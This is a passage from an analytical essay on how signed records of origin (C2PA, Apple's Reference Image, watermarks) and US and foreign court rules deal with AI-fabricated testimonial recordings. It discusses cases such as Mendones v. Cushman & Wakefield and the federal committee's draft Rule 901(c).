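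A signature is of little use if nobody knows whose key made it. A certificate authority, an organisation that vouches for keys, therefore issues a certificate that links the public key to a signer. Web browsers use the same type of certificate to check websites. C2PA keeps a list of authorities it trusts, which issue certificates to hardware and software. The certificate here would link the key to the camera and would contain nothing about the nurse.

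If the camera is online, it can also get a time-stamp from a separate trusted service, which proves that the file existed by then. According to C2PA's guide to the standard (2025), a reporter without a connection can add a time-stamp later, but only before the certificate expires. A late time-stamp proves only that the file existed by that later date. Without any time-stamp, the record becomes invalid when the certificate expires.

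In the newsroom, an editor cuts the interview from 12 minutes to 90 seconds and adds a map. The editing program checks the camera's record and stores the result in a new record, which has its own hash and signature. The new record lists the full interview as a "parent" and the map as a "component". If an AI tool drew the map, the record can list the prompt as an "input". A viewer can learn that someone shortened the interview, but the record does not contain the ten and a half minutes that were cut, in which the nurse may have said that she only heard the missile.

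The reporter then uploads the clip to a social media platform, which compresses it. This changes the data, so the hash no longer matches. The platform can add a new record that accounts for the change, but many platforms lose or remove the old one. To guard against this, the newsroom can store a copy of the record in a database and hide an identifier in the video that leads back to it. If that fails, software can search the database for a similar-looking video. The search can return a near match, so C2PA recommends that a person review the result.

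Finally, a viewer's software checks four things:

- **The hash.** It recalculates the hash and compares it with the one in the record.
- **The signature.** It uses the public key to confirm that nobody has altered the claim.
- **The certificate.** It confirms that a trusted authority issued the certificate and has not withdrawn it.
- **The time-stamp.** It confirms that the signature dates from a time when the certificate was valid.

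If the clip passes, nobody has changed it since the last signature, and the signer held a certificate that C2PA trusts.

### Apple's digital negative

Apple (2026) argues that this chain is too easy to break. Many cameras sign a picture only after software has processed it, so an attacker who controls the software can swap the picture before the camera signs it. A compromised editing program can also corrupt the record later, and Apple says the viewer would have no way to notice.

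Apple's alternative, Reference Image, is an optional mode on the main camera of the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max. The sensor signs the raw pixels before any other part of the phone can access them, producing a secure "digital negative". If the photographer chooses to develop it, Apple's cloud servers check the signature, turn the raw data into a viewable picture with as little processing as possible, and sign that picture with a key that all Reference Images share. The photographer can still edit the ordinary version of the photo, but anything removed from it stays visible in the Reference Image.

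The phone relies on time-stamps from Apple rather than its own clock. It collects one about every 15 minutes and another soon after each photo. If it received one at 14:02, took the photo at 14:10 and received the next at 14:11, the record proves that the photo dates from those nine minutes. If the phone had no signal from noon until evening, as may often happen in a besieged city, the record could prove only that it took the photo at some point that afternoon.

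Apple's description and Sony's service for individual photographers both cover photographs. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* states that, as of December 2026, it does not support video. This matters for testimony because a signed photograph can show that a woman stood outside a damaged hospital, but it does not record what she said.

### Hidden watermarks and missing marks

A hidden watermark is part of the picture or sound itself, unlike a provenance record, so it can remain after a platform has dropped the record. Google's SynthID, for example, makes changes to an image that people can't see but a matching detector can find. A watermark usually carries far less information than a provenance record, often little more than which company's generator made the item.

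Finding a watermark can confirm that an item is AI-made. In July 2026, Google's detector helped debunk a fake photograph of Senator Mitch McConnell in hospital. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews this case among others. Some companies use both watermarks and signed records. OpenAI, for example, adds SynthID watermarks and C2PA records to its images.

A missing watermark doesn't prove that an item is genuine. The generator may never have added one, or it may have been lost or removed. Suppose that half of 1,000 clips are synthetic and that 60% of the synthetic ones carry a detectable watermark. Of the 700 clips without one, 200 would be synthetic, or 29%, so a missing watermark would be weak evidence that a clip is genuine. But propagandists can choose generators that add no watermark. If only 10% of the synthetic clips carried one, 450 of the 950 unmarked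 clips would be synthetic, or 47%, which is barely below the original 50%.

The absence of a provenance record is even less informative. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets technical standards for news media, checks the images it samples for C2PA records. By July 2026 it had found them in 15 of 6,845 images (0.22%), according to its *C2PA content credentials*, so anyone who treated unsigned images as suspect would have suspected nearly all of them.

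### What a valid record shows about a witness

Suppose a propagandist hires an actor, dresses him as a Ukrainian soldier and films him in a forest with a camera that cryptographically signs its footage. The actor says that his officers abandoned him near Pokrovsk. The propagandist uses no AI, and the file passes every check.

| Question | What a valid record can show | The staged soldier |
|---|---|---|
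| What made the file? | The camera or program that signed it | A real camera |
| When? | A time or range of times, if there is a trusted time-stamp | The day of filming |
| Where? | A location, if the camera recorded one | A forest, perhaps far from Pokrovsk |
| Who signed it? | A device, company, newsroom or pseudonym | The camera |
| Has anyone changed it since? | Yes or no | No |
| Who is speaking? | Nothing | An actor |
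| Did the speaker see the event? | Nothing | No |
| Is the account true? | Nothing | No |

The location could expose the propagandist, but only if he forgot to turn location recording off. A newsroom can add its own signed statement that the speaker is a certain soldier. The signature shows only who made the statement, so its reliability depends on the newsroom's checks.

C2PA acknowledges this limit in its guiding principles, which state that the specification should not judge whether provenance data is "good" or "bad", only whether it is valid and belongs to the file. Wu and colleagues likewise conclude that valid credentials can document how a file was produced without confirming that the event happened. The public may assume that credentials prove more than this. A badge marked "verified" could make the staged soldier more convincing than an honest one with an old phone, so "recorded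 with a camera" would be a safer label.

A forger could also point a signing camera at a screen playing a synthetic clip. Sony says its cameras can check that the subject was three-dimensional rather than a flat image on a screen. Apple analyses the raw sensor data for signs of fraud, but according to Gregory, its technical paper does not specify whether this includes checking for photographs of screens. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that developers raised the same problem online.

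If such checks work, a signed video still has some value against false witnesses, because propagandists have to go back to hiring actors, whom someone may recognise. Staging videos of a thousand soldiers would also take far more work than generating them. I think this is a better argument for cameras that sign their footage than any claim that they establish the truth.

### Who uses the records, and who shows them

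Cameras were the first devices to support signed records of origin, with Leica and Nikon starting in 2022 and Sony and Fujifilm following in 2024, according to PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck* (2025). PetaPixel used a browser extension that displays the records for two weeks and found it mostly useless, because so few pictures online had any. Canon launched its own service on 11 May 2026, as PYMNTS's *Tech’s Big Push to Make AI Content Traceable* reports. Google's Pixel phones use C2PA, while Apple has built a separate system.

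Many other companies formally support Content Credentials. Microsoft's *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice* counts more than 6,000 members and affiliates behind them, and Gutelle (2026) reports that TikTok joined C2PA's steering committee in July 2026. But membership doesn't ensure that viewers see the credentials.

Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, has twice tested how platforms label AI content. For its October 2025 audit, it published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Andy Parsons of Adobe, one of the people behind C2PA, told Indicator that many platforms read signed records of origin but sometimes use them only internally.

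The second audit, in March 2026, used more than 200 items. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* gives these results:

| Platform | Share of AI items labelled |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | About 50% |
| TikTok | About a third |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) |

Every platform except Instagram had improved. Many of the failures came from mismatched formats. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* explains that OpenAI and Google used different versions of the C2PA standard, and Pinterest could read only OpenAI's. Meta's generator used a simpler IPTC tag, which Instagram apparently read and LinkedIn did not. The system worked well when the formats matched, and LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything OpenAI's models had made. This suggests the platforms could fix much of the problem if they wanted to.

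Both audits measured labels on AI content, but a real witness, such as a soldier who films with a signing camera, needs the platform to keep and show the camera's record. A platform could label every AI-generated video correctly and still discard that record.

Tools for checking a file directly are also often missing or unreliable. In August 2026, Indicator and WITNESS examined 13 companies for Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*. Seven had no dedicated public tool, and only one of the available tools recognised all the test images from its own company's generator, according to Compliance Week.

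### Witnesses with old phones or reasons to hide

A record that helps a witness prove where her video came from could also help the police find her. It may contain the time, the place and details of her device. If her camera signed everything with one identifiable key, the police could match her video of a beating to the holiday photos on her public account. WITNESS's *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk* examines how such records could increase surveillance of journalists and human rights defenders.

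C2PA replies that the standard is optional and requires no sensitive information. Its *Due Diligence Actions* lists two main protections, redaction and the option to sign anonymously or under a pseudonym. Redaction lets someone delete an item, such as the location, from an earlier record, and the new record must declare the deletion. This can't help if the police already have a copy of the original file. WITNESS (2022) welcomed both protections in the first version of the standard.

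*Privacy for C2PA signers* (Paquin, 2026) gives the example of a photographer who documents human rights abuses and wants to hide her name but disclose that she works for a news agency. The agency could sign her photographs on her behalf. Viewers would then trust the agency, much as viewers of *Welcome to Chechnya* trusted its director.

Privacy reduces credibility, however. Someone using a pseudonym can earn trust over years of accurate reports, but the longer they use it, the more material there is for identifying them. A fully anonymous signature avoids that risk, but it also hides the identity of propagandists. Apple chose anonymity. Its shared signature prevents outsiders from linking two pictures to the same phone, and the company can revoke a fraudulent picture without exposing the photographer. In comments collected by InfoQ, developers pointed out that this anonymity depends on Apple's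 cloud.

A standard's protections also depend on the companies that build products with it. World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* warns that products could override C2PA's privacy guidance. A frightened witness is unlikely to check her phone's settings before filming.

The cost of equipment excludes other witnesses. Apple's system requires one of its newest and most expensive phones, while someone fleeing a war may have an old one. C2PA acknowledges that older devices and operating systems limit the use of its standard, and proposes to address this as it develops the specification. Capture apps such as ProofMode, which grew out of work by WITNESS and the Guardian Project, are an alternative to buying a special camera, but they can't sign pixels inside the sensor.

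A better reply is that someone else can sign the file later. C2PA allows an organisation to add a record to a file that has none. A human rights group could receive an unsigned video, question the woman who filmed it and then sign it. This wouldn't prove which device made the video or when, but viewers would know who had examined it. For testimony, a careful interviewer's signature may be worth more than a camera's, because the interviewer can ask the woman how she knows what she claims.

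### Laws for platforms and devices

California has gone furthest in requiring companies to support signed records of origin. Its AI Transparency Act takes effect in stages (Morgan Lewis, *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative*, 2026; Orrick, 2025; PolicyRisk).

| Date | Who must comply | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Generators with more than one million monthly users | Mark their output and offer a public detection tool |
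| 1 January 2027 | Social media, file-sharing, mass messaging and search services with more than two million monthly users | Detect records, show users a notice, let them inspect the data, and not knowingly remove it where keeping it is technically feasible |
| 1 January 2028 | Makers of new cameras, phones and other capture devices sold in the state | Offer a hidden record in each recording, switched on by default |

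From 2027 the law also bars websites from distributing downloadable AI systems that don't comply with its marking rules. Penalties are $5,000 per violation, according to AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)*. State authorities enforce the law, and private individuals can't sue under it.

The platform rule should help real witnesses the most. It covers records from cameras as well as generators, and the notice must include the name of the device or AI system and whether there is a digital signature. The European Union's AI Act, by comparison, concentrates on marking and disclosing synthetic content. But a platform may dispute what is "technically feasible" by claiming that it can't compress millions of videos and keep every record intact.

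The device rule has more mixed effects. Because the record is on by default, people who never change a setting will have some proof of origin. The record must include the device's maker and the time and date, as Seers notes, but it doesn't have to name the owner. People in danger will still need to know that they can switch it off.

The platform duties apply only to data that follows a widely adopted specification from an established standards body. C2PA's format is the obvious candidate. Apple's format may not qualify, and if it doesn't, a platform could legally discard the signature on a Reference Image.

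Other states are following. Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Drives States to Act as Federal Rules Lag* reports that Washington's version takes effect on 1 February 2027 and that Utah's device rules start on the same day as California's. Connecticut has also passed a law on provenance data, and bills are pending in Arizona and Ohio. Platforms rarely build a separate product for each state, so these laws could also improve what viewers elsewhere see.

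## Court authentication: the case for the existing rules and the case for a stricter test

Most recordings that reach a court carry no signed record of origin, so the party offering a recording usually needs a person to say what it is. American federal courts require little more. A judge who doubts a video must normally still let the jury see it if reasonable jurors could find it genuine. The committee that drafts the federal evidence rules has written a stricter test for suspected AI fakes but has decided not to propose it for now.

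### How a recording gets past Rule 901

Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the proponent, the party offering an item, must say what it is and produce enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that this description is correct. If a prosecutor offers a phone video as a recording of Anna Reed, a shop assistant, describing a robbery, the evidence must support a finding that the video shows Reed and that she spoke those words. Rule 901 does not require the prosecutor to show that she described the robbery truthfully.

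The rule gives examples of sufficient evidence, and four of them matter most for testimonial media:

- **A witness with knowledge.** The friend who held the phone can say that she filmed Reed and that this is the video she made.
- **Distinctive characteristics.** Reed's tattoo, the room behind her or a detail that few other people knew can connect the video to her, even if nobody who watched the filming testifies.
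- **Voice identification.** Someone who knows Reed's voice can say that it is hers.
- **Process evidence.** A technician can describe the system that made the recording and show that it produces accurate results, as with a shop's security camera.

Under Rule 902, some items, such as newspapers and sealed public records, need no supporting witness at all.

Generative AI makes several of these methods less dependable. A forger can copy a tattoo or a room from real photographs, and a cloned voice may fool people who know the real one. In *Burnley v. Valentin*, a 2026 case in Virginia about a settlement agreement, the defendant said a recorded telephone call was a deepfake. After a hearing, the judge accepted the recording because a witness who knew the defendant's voice recognised it. Daniel Capra, a law professor and reporter to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), criticises this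 reasoning in a memo in the committee's agenda book, arguing that a good clone can deceive people who know the voice.

### What the judge decides and what the jury decides

Under Rule 104(a), the judge decides most questions of admissibility, such as whether an expert is qualified. The proponent must prove the necessary facts by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that they are more likely true than not. Rule 104(b) sets a lower standard when evidence is relevant only if some other fact is true. The judge then decides whether a jury could reasonably find that fact, and leaves the finding to the jury.

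Courts decide authenticity under Rule 104(b), because a video of Reed matters only if it really shows Reed. Suppose the judge thinks there is a 40% chance that it does. The judge would exclude the video under the preponderance standard, but under Rule 104(b) should admit it if a reasonable juror could put the chance above 50%. The party contesting the video can still argue to the jury that it is fake. Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026) notes that this arrangement relies on the unstated premise that people can tell genuine media from synthetic media well enough.

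In May 2026 the committee recommended changes to Rule 104 for public comment. The changes would write the preponderance standard into Rule 104(a) and remove the confusing idea of "conditional" relevance from Rule 104(b) (Furman, 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*). They would probably make no difference to a disputed video, since Rule 901 states its own lower standard.

### Why a genuine recording may still stay out

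A witness in court swears to tell the truth, risks prosecution for lying and has to answer the other side's questions. A recording offers none of these protections. The hearsay rule therefore generally bars a party from using a statement made outside court to prove that the statement is true. Even if everyone agrees that the video shows Reed saying "Tom Hall took the money", the prosecutor normally can't use it to prove that Hall took the money. Reed has to testify in court, or the prosecutor has to find an exception, such as the one for things people say in the shock of a startling event.

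The hearsay rule probably keeps out more invented eyewitnesses than Rule 901 does. A litigant who offers a video of a bystander who doesn't exist has to explain why the bystander isn't in court, and can't avoid the rule by saying that nobody spoke, because that would be admitting the video is fake.

A fake of the opposing party is more dangerous, because the hearsay rule does not bar a party's own statements when the other side offers them. Scott Schlegel, a Louisiana appeal judge, told NBC News that his wife could cheaply clone his voice, make a threatening message and take it to any courthouse. He expected a judge to sign a restraining order "every single time". Rule 901 is the main obstacle to admitting such a recording, and testimony from someone who recognises his voice could satisfy it.

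An amendment to the hearsay rules may give fake recordings of real witnesses another use. It would let jurors treat the earlier inconsistent statements of any witness who testifies as evidence of what happened. According to the minutes of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025), it was due to take effect on 1 December 2026, subject to final approvals. A litigant could then confront an honest witness with a fake clip in which she appears to tell a different story, though she would be there to deny it.

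Authentication also can't help when nobody mistakes a synthetic video for a real one, as in *State v. Horcasitas*.

### The fabricated video in Mendones

*Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield* (2025) is the best evidence that judges can already deal with synthetic testimony. The plaintiffs in this California housing dispute submitted two videos, Exhibits 6A and 6C, that appeared to show a witness named Geri Haas. The videos borrowed the likeness of a real person, and Exhibit 36 was an authentic video of her.

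Judge Victoria Kolakowski compared the three. The woman in the first two bore only "a passing resemblance" to Haas and had a different accent, speech rhythm and gestures. She spoke in a monotone, chose odd words and didn't pause where a person would, and her mouth didn't match her words. According to NBC News, which the agenda book quotes, her face was fuzzy and she twitched and repeated her expressions every few seconds.

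The file data for one of the videos also conflicted with the plaintiffs' account of how they made it. The data listed an iPhone 6 as the recording device, but the method they described required features that only an iPhone 15 or later has. Kolakowski also found a picture elsewhere in their evidence in which a man appeared in colour against a black-and-white background from a doorbell camera, and she concluded that someone had pasted him in.

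Kolakowski ended the plaintiffs' case with a terminating sanction. She could have excluded the videos and let the case continue, but she wanted to deter other litigants and thought the plaintiffs had seriously abused the trust of the court and the defendants. The risk of losing a whole case gives litigants a strong reason not to fabricate a witness, and no amendment to Rule 901 would add much to that deterrent.

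But the threat works only if judges catch enough of the fakes. Capra says the Mendones video was apparently "one of the worst deepfakes ever". Kolakowski also had a genuine recording of Haas, which would not have existed if the plaintiffs had invented a witness. She still suspected other exhibits but said she lacked the time, money and technical expertise to determine whether they were genuine.

### Amyda and the cost of baseless claims

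In *State v. Amyda*, the Iowa courts faced the opposite problem, a defendant who suggested without evidence that a recording was fake. A woman received a video of someone sexually abusing her while she slept. She recognised her bedroom, clothes and body, and a distinctive tattoo on the defendant's hand. The police never found the device that recorded the video and could not trace the file's history.

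The defendant argued that the prosecution needed a witness who had seen the abuse or could explain how someone made the recording. He also relied on the best-evidence rule, which restricts the use of copies when there is a genuine question about whether the original is authentic. The trial judge admitted the video, and a jury convicted him. Iowa's Court of Appeals and then its Supreme Court upheld the conviction. *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* (Brown, 2026) reports that the Supreme Court found the woman's detailed identification sufficient under Iowa's version of Rule 901, and that the court said the defence had pointed to well-known deepfakes but to nothing suspicious about this video.

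A rule requiring proof against every imaginable fake would have helped this defendant and harmed the woman, who was asleep and couldn't testify to the abuse itself. The video recorded an event, but the same reasoning would protect a genuine recorded statement whose maker no longer has the phone.

Federal judges have rejected similar claims, sometimes after much more work. In *DeMissie v. Ford* (2026), a man suing a casino in Nevada said that "deepfake insertions" made him appear to say things he had never said. His evidence was a 2.44-second jolt in the surveillance footage. The police and the casino's owner supplied sworn statements, one of them with a forensic analyst's report, and the judge watched the footage before finding no sign of alteration. The existing rules produced a sensible result, but the other side still had to bring in an expert to answer a weak claim.

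Some judges also let unsupported claims reach the jury. In the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, Audrey Mitchell describes a trial in which a defence lawyer asked a government agent whether AI could have manipulated a video. The judge allowed the questions even though the lawyer could offer no support for the theory. Mitchell thinks judges can stop this with existing tools, such as lawyers' professional duty to raise only points with a basis in law and fact.

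### How often judges see these disputes

In January 2026 the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency, asked judges whether any litigant had challenged a video, photograph or audio recording as a deepfake. Of the 931 who responded, 15 said yes, 914 said no and two did not answer the question. Ten of the 15 had seen one such challenge in 2024 and 2025, one had seen two, and four had seen three or four each, for a total of 24 to 28.

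Furman, the federal judge who chairs the committee, cites the 15 judges as a reason to wait. The figure only partly supports waiting, because the survey counted challenges, not fakes. It would have included a baseless claim like the one in Nevada and missed a fake that fooled everyone. More than half of the judges surveyed did not respond, and the survey did not cover state courts, which handle most family disputes and restraining orders.

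The researchers tried to trace the cases and found only four. In one, a party had submitted its expert report too late. Another concerned a zoomed-in clip rather than a deepfake. In the third, the docket (the court's public list of filings) showed no dispute about evidence. The fourth was the case of the Texas informant.

Judges who had never faced a challenge were more likely to want the rules amended (487 of 889, or 55%) than those who had (5 of 15). The second group is too small to show that experience makes judges more content with the existing rules. The stronger finding is that 82% of the judges who had never faced a challenge would ask the challenger for some initial showing before looking further. Of the judges who reported how they had handled an actual challenge, only 8 of 17 had done so.

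### Will jurors adjust by themselves?

The law professor Edward Cheng argues that deepfakes call for no new rule. People trust recordings because forgery used to be hard. As it becomes easy, jurors will trust recordings less and pay more attention to the person who presents them. Courts also have no special authentication rules for mistaken eyewitnesses or skilful liars. They generally rely on cross-examination, experts and sometimes a warning to the jury.

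His argument works fairly well for an account that a live witness can repeat. If jurors stop trusting Reed's video, the prosecutor can call Reed. The argument works much less well for someone whose only evidence is a recording, such as the woman in Iowa or the family of a witness who has died. A general loss of trust lowers the value of genuine recordings as well as fake ones. Capra makes this point in his reply to Cheng and adds that jurors could be fooled for years before they adjust.

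### An indictment in Texas

A judge in Texas reported the most worrying case in the survey. A confidential informant gave the federal government false audiovisual evidence, which led to an innocent person being indicted. Prosecutors later had the charges dismissed without giving a reason on the docket. The explanation came out in open court only in January 2026, at the sentencing hearing in *United States v. Hernandez*, after the informant had pleaded guilty to obstruction of justice.

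*Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) rightly stresses that nobody has established that generative AI made the recordings. An informant could instead have edited real recordings or staged a scene. The case is still evidence that a fabricated recording can lead to criminal charges and leave almost no trace in court records, so a small number of published rulings does not prove that fakes are rare.

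The case is weaker evidence for amending Rule 901. The rules of evidence, apart from those on privilege, don't apply to the grand juries that issue federal indictments, so a stricter rule for trials would not have stopped this indictment. The government could have prevented it by checking the informant's story and examining the device before seeking charges.

### Proposals for a stricter rule

Rebecca Delfino, a law professor, wants judges rather than juries to decide whether evidence is authentic. Law360's *Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews* quotes her as saying "seeing is no longer believing" and reports that she based the proposal partly on early studies in which jurors could not reliably detect deepfakes. Judges see more disputed evidence than any juror, and can hold a hearing before the jury sees a video it may be unable to forget. But they are not forensic experts,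 as Kolakowski acknowledged. The change would also take the final decision on a crucial fact away from the jury, which a criminal defendant might reasonably resent. Delfino said the committee dismissed her proposal "out of hand".

Paul Grimm, a former federal judge, and Maura Grossman, a computer scientist and lawyer, made two proposals. One was that the rules should require process evidence to come from a process that is both valid and reliable. The test under Rule 901 is whether a process gives an "accurate" result, while the test under the rule on experts is whether a method is "reliable". Scientists call a method valid if it measures the right thing and reliable if it gives consistent results. EDRM's *The Problem of Deepfakes and AI-Generated Evidence* compares a valid but unreliable method to shots scattered around the centre of a target, and a reliable but invalid one to shots clustered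 in the wrong place.

Their other proposal was a new Rule 901(c) for fabricated electronic evidence. Once the opponent had shown that an item was probably fake, the judge would have admitted it only if its value as proof outweighed its unfair effect on the opponent. Capra disliked this too, and a balancing test does seem out of place here. A fake video of a witness has almost no value as proof, so a judge who thinks a video is probably fake should exclude it.

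### Draft Rule 901(c) in two steps

The committee kept the rule number but replaced the balancing test. Its working draft applies when a party claims that generative AI fabricated all or part of an item:

1. **The opponent** must present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that AI fabricated it. Saying "it could be a deepfake" is not enough.
2. **The proponent** must then convince the judge that the item is "more likely than not authentic".

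The ordinary low threshold applies if the opponent fails at the first step. If the proponent succeeds at the second step, the jury sees the item and can still reject it. The draft also calls for the opponent to give reasonable notice, which would let the judge settle most disputes before trial. It also covers items that need no authenticating witness under Rule 902.

A note attached to the draft explains that a witness with knowledge would ordinarily no longer be enough at the second step, because the witness may sincerely mistake a deepfake for the real thing. The proponent might need the original phone. Lars Daniel, a forensic examiner whose article Capra quotes, considers examining the source device the only consistently reliable method. A phone stores a photograph among thousands of others, and its system logs record when the photograph appeared and which program created it. The examination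 can still fail if someone used the phone to photograph a fake image on a screen.

Neither the draft nor its note settles whether a sworn denial is enough at the first step. If it is, anyone willing to lie under oath can force the proponent to pay for a forensic examination. If it isn't, a person whose voice was cloned may have no way to start an inquiry, because their own denial is often the only evidence they have. In the survey, 679 judges described the showing they would want, and 283 of them said that some minimal evidence would be enough, with an affidavit as one example. A sensible compromise would be to accept a denial that is specific enough to check, such as a statement that the alleged speaker was on a flight at the time of the call.

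### Mendones under both rules

The videos of Haas show where the draft would change the outcome. Suppose the plaintiffs offer Exhibit 6C to a federal jury and have an answer to the hearsay objection, and one of them testifies, "That is Geri Haas, and I filmed her."

Under the present rule, this testimony would usually be enough to admit the video. The defendants could point to Exhibit 36, the mouth movements and the iPhone data, but the judge would exclude the video only if no reasonable juror could think it genuine. Exhibit 6C was bad enough that a judge might well exclude it.

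Under the draft rule, the same three pieces of evidence would easily satisfy the first step. The plaintiffs would then have to persuade the judge that the video was probably genuine. Their own testimony would not usually be enough, so they would lose without Haas or the original phone.

The difference is clearer for better fakes and for genuine recordings.

| Video offered | Present rule | Draft Rule 901(c) |
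|---|---|---|
| Exhibit 6C, with its visible faults | Probably excluded | Excluded |
| A convincing fake that the phone data contradicts | Jury decides | Excluded unless the plaintiffs find stronger proof |
| A flawless fake that nothing contradicts | Jury decides | Jury decides |
| A genuine video that the defendants merely call fake | Jury decides | Jury decides |

The draft therefore helps mainly with the second row. It does not help against a perfect fake of an invented witness, because the opponent has no real person to ask and no evidence to start an inquiry with.

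An example with invented rates illustrates what the second step might gain and lose. Suppose that 100 recordings pass the first step, 60 of them fake, and that judges and juries each judge 75% of both kinds correctly. Under the present rule, juries would believe 15 fakes and 30 genuine recordings. If juries heard only the recordings that a judge had believed, and judges and juries made their mistakes independently, juries would believe about four fakes and 22 or 23 genuine recordings. In practice, judges and juries would share many mistakes, so both reductions would be smaller, but any filter of this kind will still exclude some honest witnesses.

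### Proposed Rule 707 addresses a different problem

The committee has also worked on a proposed Rule 707, which people easily confuse with the deepfake draft, Rule 901(c). The deepfake draft covers items that one side presents as genuine and the other says were made by AI. Rule 707 covers evidence that everyone knows came from AI, such as a program's conclusion that two faces match, and is meant to establish whether the program is reliable.

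A human expert who compared two faces would have to satisfy Rule 702, which requires sufficient data and reliable methods. A police officer who merely ran a face-comparison program might avoid those requirements by giving the jury the program's answer. Nicole Owens, a federal defender in Idaho, told the committee that this already happens. She noted that authentication shows that a system produced an output, but not that the output is right.

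The version the committee published in August 2025 applied the standards of Rule 702 to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* explains that this version did not cover simple scientific instruments. After receiving more than 70 written comments, the committee narrowed the term to artificial intelligence and added a notice requirement. The revised version would ordinarily require an expert to explain the system.

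Both rules could come up in the same case. If the defendants in Mendones had wanted to tell a jury that a detector rated Exhibit 6C as 86% likely to be fake, Rule 707 would have required them to show that the detector was reliable. The rule would not have applied to Exhibit 6C itself, because the plaintiffs presented it as a real woman speaking, not as the output of a program.

### New York and Canada

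No American state measure discussed here has enacted the federal draft's two steps, although the Utah Supreme Court Advisory Committee on the Rules of Evidence (2025) listed its own versions of Rules 707 and 901 as "in draft" in January 2025. New York has instead changed its approach through a court decision. In *Matter of M.S.*, decided in February 2026, its highest court ruled four to three that a family court should not have accepted videos that appeared to show an adult having sex with a child.

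Furniture and other details in the videos matched the real home. The majority thought this proved little, because people who fabricate videos often start from pictures of real places. The majority was also concerned that a party who had held the videos had technical skills. The dissenting judges replied that nobody had produced evidence of fabrication. Judge Madeline Singas quoted the federal draft with approval and warned that the ruling could force litigants to hire a video expert whenever someone "cries 'deepfake'".

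The New York majority were right that matching details are weaker evidence than they used to be. The Iowa courts relied on the same kind of details, although the woman there could also identify her own body and the defendant's tattoo. But New York's approach puts most of the burden on the party with the recording. Under the federal draft, a general suspicion about someone's technical skill would probably not have been enough to start an inquiry.

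In October 2026, the Canadian Judicial Council, which issues guidance for federally appointed judges, published updated guidelines on AI and digital evidence (Mach, 2026, *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines*). The guidelines tell judges how to apply existing principles to two risks: that a party presents fake evidence as genuine, or that a party calls genuine evidence fake (Lee, 2026, *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*). They are not binding and create no new test.

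The Council advises judges to look at the rest of the evidence when someone claims that an item is fabricated. They should not accept the claim merely because the technology exists, or dismiss it without considering it. One of its examples is *R. v. Medow* (2025), in which an Ontario court accepted that deepfakes are improving but rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated police body-camera footage.

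| | What a bare claim of "deepfake" achieves | What happens if there is evidence of fabrication |
|---|---|---|
| Present federal rule | Usually nothing, though some judges let the jury hear it | Jury decides if it could reasonably find the item genuine |
| Draft Rule 901(c) | Nothing | Proponent must convince the judge that the item is probably genuine |
| New York after *M.S.* | Possibly a demand for expert proof, according to the dissent | Proponent needs more than matching details |
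| Canadian guidance | Nothing by itself | Judge weighs it with the other evidence |

Canada's approach is faster, since a council can update guidance within months, while a federal rule takes years. Guidance also leaves more to the individual judge, so two courts may treat similar recordings differently. American judges have a comparable short guide from the National Center for State Courts and the Thomson Reuters Institute. It tells them to ask where an item came from, who had access to it, whether anyone altered it and what corroborates it. Those questions would be useful under any of the four approaches.

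### Where the federal rules stand

The committee has studied deepfakes since 2023. *A Deepfake Evidentiary Rule (Just in Case)* describes an early version of Rule 901(c) that the committee considered in November 2024. Bloomberg Government's *Judiciary Panel Debates AI, Deepfakes as Shutdown Continues* reports that a year later, at a meeting during the government shutdown, Furman suggested working with the Federal Judicial Center. The survey came after that meeting.

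By April 2026 Capra was leaning towards publishing the draft. He had earlier told the committee that the rule would rarely be needed, but he now had several cases to show them. He pointed out that a rule released for comment that spring could not take effect before 1 December 2028, and that the committee could withdraw it if the fakes didn't appear in court.

On 7 May the committee kept the draft in reserve and sent neither AI rule out for comment. Overley (2026) called this a dramatic delay in *Judiciary Panel Punts AI Rules, Mulls Judges' Survey Results*. The committee wanted to hear first from technologists and trial lawyers, and planned an October symposium on whether the two rules were necessary and how to write them (LCJ, *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*). It scheduled its Boston meeting for 15 October (PolicyRisk, *Evidence Rules Advisors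 Schedule Boston October Gathering*, 2026).

International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake Evidence* (2026) reported on 16 October that OpenAI and Meta had warned of difficulties ahead for courts. The symposium did not produce a rule, and by early November officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*. The obstacles included the burden on litigators, the slow pace of rulemaking and disagreement over how to define AI.

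Waiting is defensible while there are so few known cases, but on Capra's timetable, a draft that goes out for comment in 2027 could not become law before the end of 2029.

### What would show that the present threshold fails

None of the cases so far shows that the present rule let a synthetic witness deceive a federal jury. Kolakowski caught the fake in Mendones, the defendant in Amyda had no evidence of fabrication, and the Texas charges never went to trial.

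In a decisive case, the opponent would have real evidence that a recording was synthetic, such as contradictory phone data or an alibi for the supposed speaker. The judge would say that the recording was probably fake but admit it under the present rule because a reasonable juror could disagree. The jury would rely on it, and a confession or a recovered device would later prove that AI had made it. The draft rule would have kept the recording out.

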